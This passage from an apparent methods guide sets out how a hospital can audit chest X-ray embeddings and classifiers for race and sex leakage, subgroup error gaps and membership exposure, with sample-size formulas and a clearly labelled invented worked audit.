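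$$\text{Var} = \frac{u}{n_1 n_0}\left[1 + \left(\frac{N}{2}-1\right)\frac{1+2u}{2+u}\right]$$

The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of its variance. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* recommends an interval no wider than 0.1. That width requires 158 patients for an AUROC of 0.90 and two groups of equal size. For an AUROC of 0.78 and a group that makes up 5% of patients, it requires about 1,720 patients, 86 of them in the group.

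If 30% of those 86 have an effusion, only 26 remain for calculating the score among patients with effusion, and that score's interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.87. The hospital should therefore plan the sample around the smallest group within a diagnosis. He et al. required at least 20 test images with and without the attribute for each diagnosis.

The formula assumes that every data point comes from a different person. If patients average 2.5 scans each and a patient's scores have a correlation of 0.8, the true interval is about 1.5 times as wide as the formula's. The simplest remedy is to test one random scan per patient. Otherwise, the tester can draw patients at random with replacement, keep all of each drawn patient's scans, and recompute the score. The tester repeats this 1,000 times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

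### Step 7: Test use, gaps and membership separately

Askari and Golnari found that a probe score can't replace these tests. To test whether the model uses the attribute, the hospital removes it and compares each patient's prediction before and after, not just the average.

To assess gaps between subgroups, an audit should measure the error that does the most harm. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), an audit method for clinical risk models, works through three cases, including sepsis alerts and predictions of death in hospital. For sepsis alerts, the priority is missed cases, because each hour of delay can lead to more deaths. For predictions of death in hospital, false alarms also matter, because they can lead doctors to raise end-of-life care with a family too early.

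Auditors should run the membership test on the classifier that the hospital or partner will release, and report the share of highly exposed patients as well as the average exposure.

### Step 8: Fix the limits in advance

Equivalence testing, which Askari and Golnari used for exposure, also suits subgroup gaps. In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) recommend setting the margin before the study and checking it against a 90% confidence interval.

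They illustrate this with the four-fifths rule from American employment guidance, under which one group's rate should be at least 80% of the other's. If a tenth of patients belong to the smaller group, a quarter of all patients are ill and the model detects 75% of cases in both groups, showing equivalence takes about 2,600 patients, including about 65 ill patients in the smaller group. In one lung cancer study they examined, only about 22 patients with Asian ancestry had the mutation the model was meant to detect, too few to show that it worked equally well for them.

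Four-fifths is also a loose standard for medicine. A model that detects 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another would just meet it. With a ratio margin, the sample size needed also depends on whether the audit compares detection rates or miss rates, although one is 100% minus the other. For the same model and margin, with a quarter of patients in the smaller group, it takes about 1,200 patients to show equivalent detection rates but 11,100 to show equivalent miss rates. A margin in percentage points requires the same number for both. There is no agreed margin for gaps in AUROC.

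A privacy limit should reflect how many patients a partner could identify, and it can't be finer than the test can measure. He and colleagues based their margin on the score their attack reached when it had nothing real to detect. The margin was 0.08 for the chest X-rays, which had few images in one diagnosis group, and about 0.02 for the much larger set of face photographs.

### An invented audit

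**Every figure in this example is invented.** A hospital wants to send a partner the embeddings of 60,000 chest X-rays from 24,000 patients, with an effusion label for each X-ray, so that the partner can build an effusion detector. The encoder is public and wasn't trained on these X-rays. The hospital won't send race or sex, but the partner has public X-rays labeled with both. The hospital's files list 10% of the patients as Black. On one randomly chosen X-ray per patient, 30% of Black patients and 38% of the others have an effusion.

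The hospital sets three limits before it starts:

- **Race.** The 95% interval for the within-diagnosis AUROC must lie entirely below 0.60. At 0.60, if the partner chose a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of other patients, only about a fifth of its flags would be right.
- **Missed effusions.** The miss rates for Black and other patients must be within 5 percentage points of each other.
- **Membership.** No more than 1 patient in 1,000 may have an attack AUROC of 0.9 or higher.

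It sets no limit for sex. It assumes the partner can infer sex and lists it in the agreement as shared data. It then fits the probes and tests them on 4,800 patients, 480 of them Black.

| What the classifier had (invented figures) | AUROC, Black or not | AUROC, sex |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion label only | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Untrained network, linear probe | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Photograph network, linear probe | 0.79 | 0.93 |
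| Embedding, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Embedding, small neural network | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Same, within each diagnosis | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Embedding, probe fitted on public X-rays | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Original X-ray, network trained on the attribute | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The embeddings exceed the limit for race, with a within-diagnosis score of 0.85 (interval 0.83 to 0.87). If the scores follow bell curves, a partner that accepted a 1% false alarm rate could identify about 470 of the 2,400 Black patients and would wrongly flag 216 others. A partner with only public X-rays would do worse, but its score of 0.74 is still over the limit. The photograph network scores almost as high as the medical encoder, so switching encoders would probably not help.

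Next, the hospital erases the linear race signal within each diagnosis. Effusion detection stays at 0.91 and individual predictions barely change, so a linear detector can work without the erased signal. The linear probe drops to 0.53, but the neural network still scores 0.78, so the erasure hasn't made the embeddings safe to send.

The hospital therefore keeps the embeddings on its own server. The partner trains its detector there and takes away only the finished classifier, so the classifier has to pass the membership test. A small neural network detects effusion with an AUROC of 0.912, but 6% of patients have an attack AUROC of 0.9 or higher. A logistic regression scores 0.910 and lowers that share to 0.05%, so the hospital chooses it.

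The 4,800 test patients include only 144 Black patients with an effusion, and a fairness test with a margin of 5 points needs about 600. The plan is therefore to divide all 24,000 patients into five parts and test each part with a detector trained on the other four, which gives 720 Black patients with an effusion. The detectors miss 22% of effusions in Black patients and 20% in the others. The 90% interval for the gap is −0.6 to 4.6 points, which is within the margin.

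That pass depends on how accurate the race labels are. If the hospital's files were as inaccurate as those of the health system in step 2, the upper end would be about 5.3 points, and the detector would fail. The hospital surveys 300 patients, estimates that $\pi - \pi'$ is 0.95, and gets a corrected upper end of 4.9 points. This is just under 5, so the hospital can say that the detector's miss rates for its Black patients and its other patients are within 5 points of each other. Another hospital would need its own test.

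### What to say and do about each result

| Result | What the hospital may say | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Strong probes stay below the limit within every diagnosis, with narrow intervals | These probes, with this many labelled patients, could not infer the attribute | Nothing for this attribute, until the encoder changes |
| The score is high overall but about 0.5 within each diagnosis | The diagnosis reveals the attribute, and the probes found nothing more in the embedding | Leave the embedding alone, but reconsider sending the diagnosis |
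| The score is high within diagnoses, but everyone with access may read the chart | The model encodes the attribute, and these people learn nothing new | Nothing, apart from keeping vectors out of logs with looser access |
| The score is high within diagnoses, and the vector leaves the hospital | The recipient can infer the attribute for some patients | Restrict access or have the partner train on site. Rely on erasure only if strong probes fail afterwards |
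| Removing the attribute barely changes predictions, and gaps are inside the margin | The model encodes the attribute, with no sign that it uses it | Nothing to the model |
| Removing the attribute changes predictions and narrows a gap | The model uses the attribute or something closely tied to it | Erase it or retrain, then recheck accuracy and gaps, if possible at a second hospital |
| A gap is outside the margin, and removal doesn't narrow it | Error rates are unequal, and removing the attribute isn't the remedy | Check the disease labels, the threshold and differences in how the disease appears |
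| A membership attack exposes some patients | Someone who already has these patients' records could learn that they were in the training data | Use a simpler classifier or train for less time. If that isn't enough, use differential privacy that covers all of a patient's records |
| An interval crosses the limit | The audit is inconclusive | Test more patients, and act as if the model had failed until then |

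The report should name the encoder and its version, the vector, the types of probe, and the number of labelled patients used to train each probe. It should also give the number of test patients in each group, the limits, and the date the hospital set them. For race, it should explain who recorded the category, how the tester merged categories, and how many patients had none. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives consensus recommendations for reporting similar details about any health dataset, including how errors differ between groups.

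A probe score alone doesn't support any of these claims:

- "The model uses race to make its diagnosis."
- "The model is biased", or, after a failed probe, "The model is fair."
- "The model learned race from our patients." An untrained network may encode it too.
- "The embeddings are anonymous." A race probe doesn't test whether someone could match an embedding to a named scan.
- "The partner knows which patients are Black." For a small group, most flags can be wrong even when the AUROC looks high.
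- "Race is a biological property visible in the lungs." The label is an administrative category, and the signal may come from the scanner.

### The case against routine audits

Fitting a probe takes few resources, but the full procedure also requires accurate labels, data from a second hospital, perhaps 200 extra classifiers for the membership test, and someone who can interpret the results. Small hospitals may have none of these. But much of the work doesn't depend on the hospital, so the developer of an encoder can run the baseline comparisons and the matching tests once and publish the results. Each hospital then has to check only its own labels, its own error gaps and the vectors it plans to send. It can skip any test whose result wouldn't change what it does.

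A more serious objection is that an audit can give false reassurance. Roy and colleagues tested their audit on synthetic patients, for whom they knew the cause of every disparity. One component checks whether a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive attribute, such as data on access to care. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When the researchers gave it the wrong columns, it missed all 48 cases in which the model caused the disparity, and it gave no warning. They point out that a clean result can mean that there is no disparity, that the test examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small.

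Fixed margins help with small groups because a wide interval counts as inconclusive rather than as a pass, but they don't help if the test examines the wrong features. A hospital can check for that by planting a known problem, such as raised risk scores for one group in a copy of the data, and seeing whether the audit detects it. A managed list of passed audits could still make staff less alert to patients' complaints, and no statistical step prevents that.

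The last objection is that checking for race leaks requires more race data. Getting better labels means asking more patients about their race and linking their answers to their scans, which creates another sensitive file that could leak. Some patients may reasonably not trust the hospital with this data, and in Europe the law may forbid collecting it for this purpose. The fitted probe is also a risk, because anyone who obtains it can infer race from other embeddings made by the same encoder.

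This is a good reason to collect less data, but not to stop testing, because a partner with public X-rays can fit its own probe even if the hospital doesn't. A survey of a few hundred volunteers is enough to estimate the error rate in the existing records. The hospital can keep the survey answers separate from patient charts, publish only group totals, and delete both the survey data and the probe when the audit ends.
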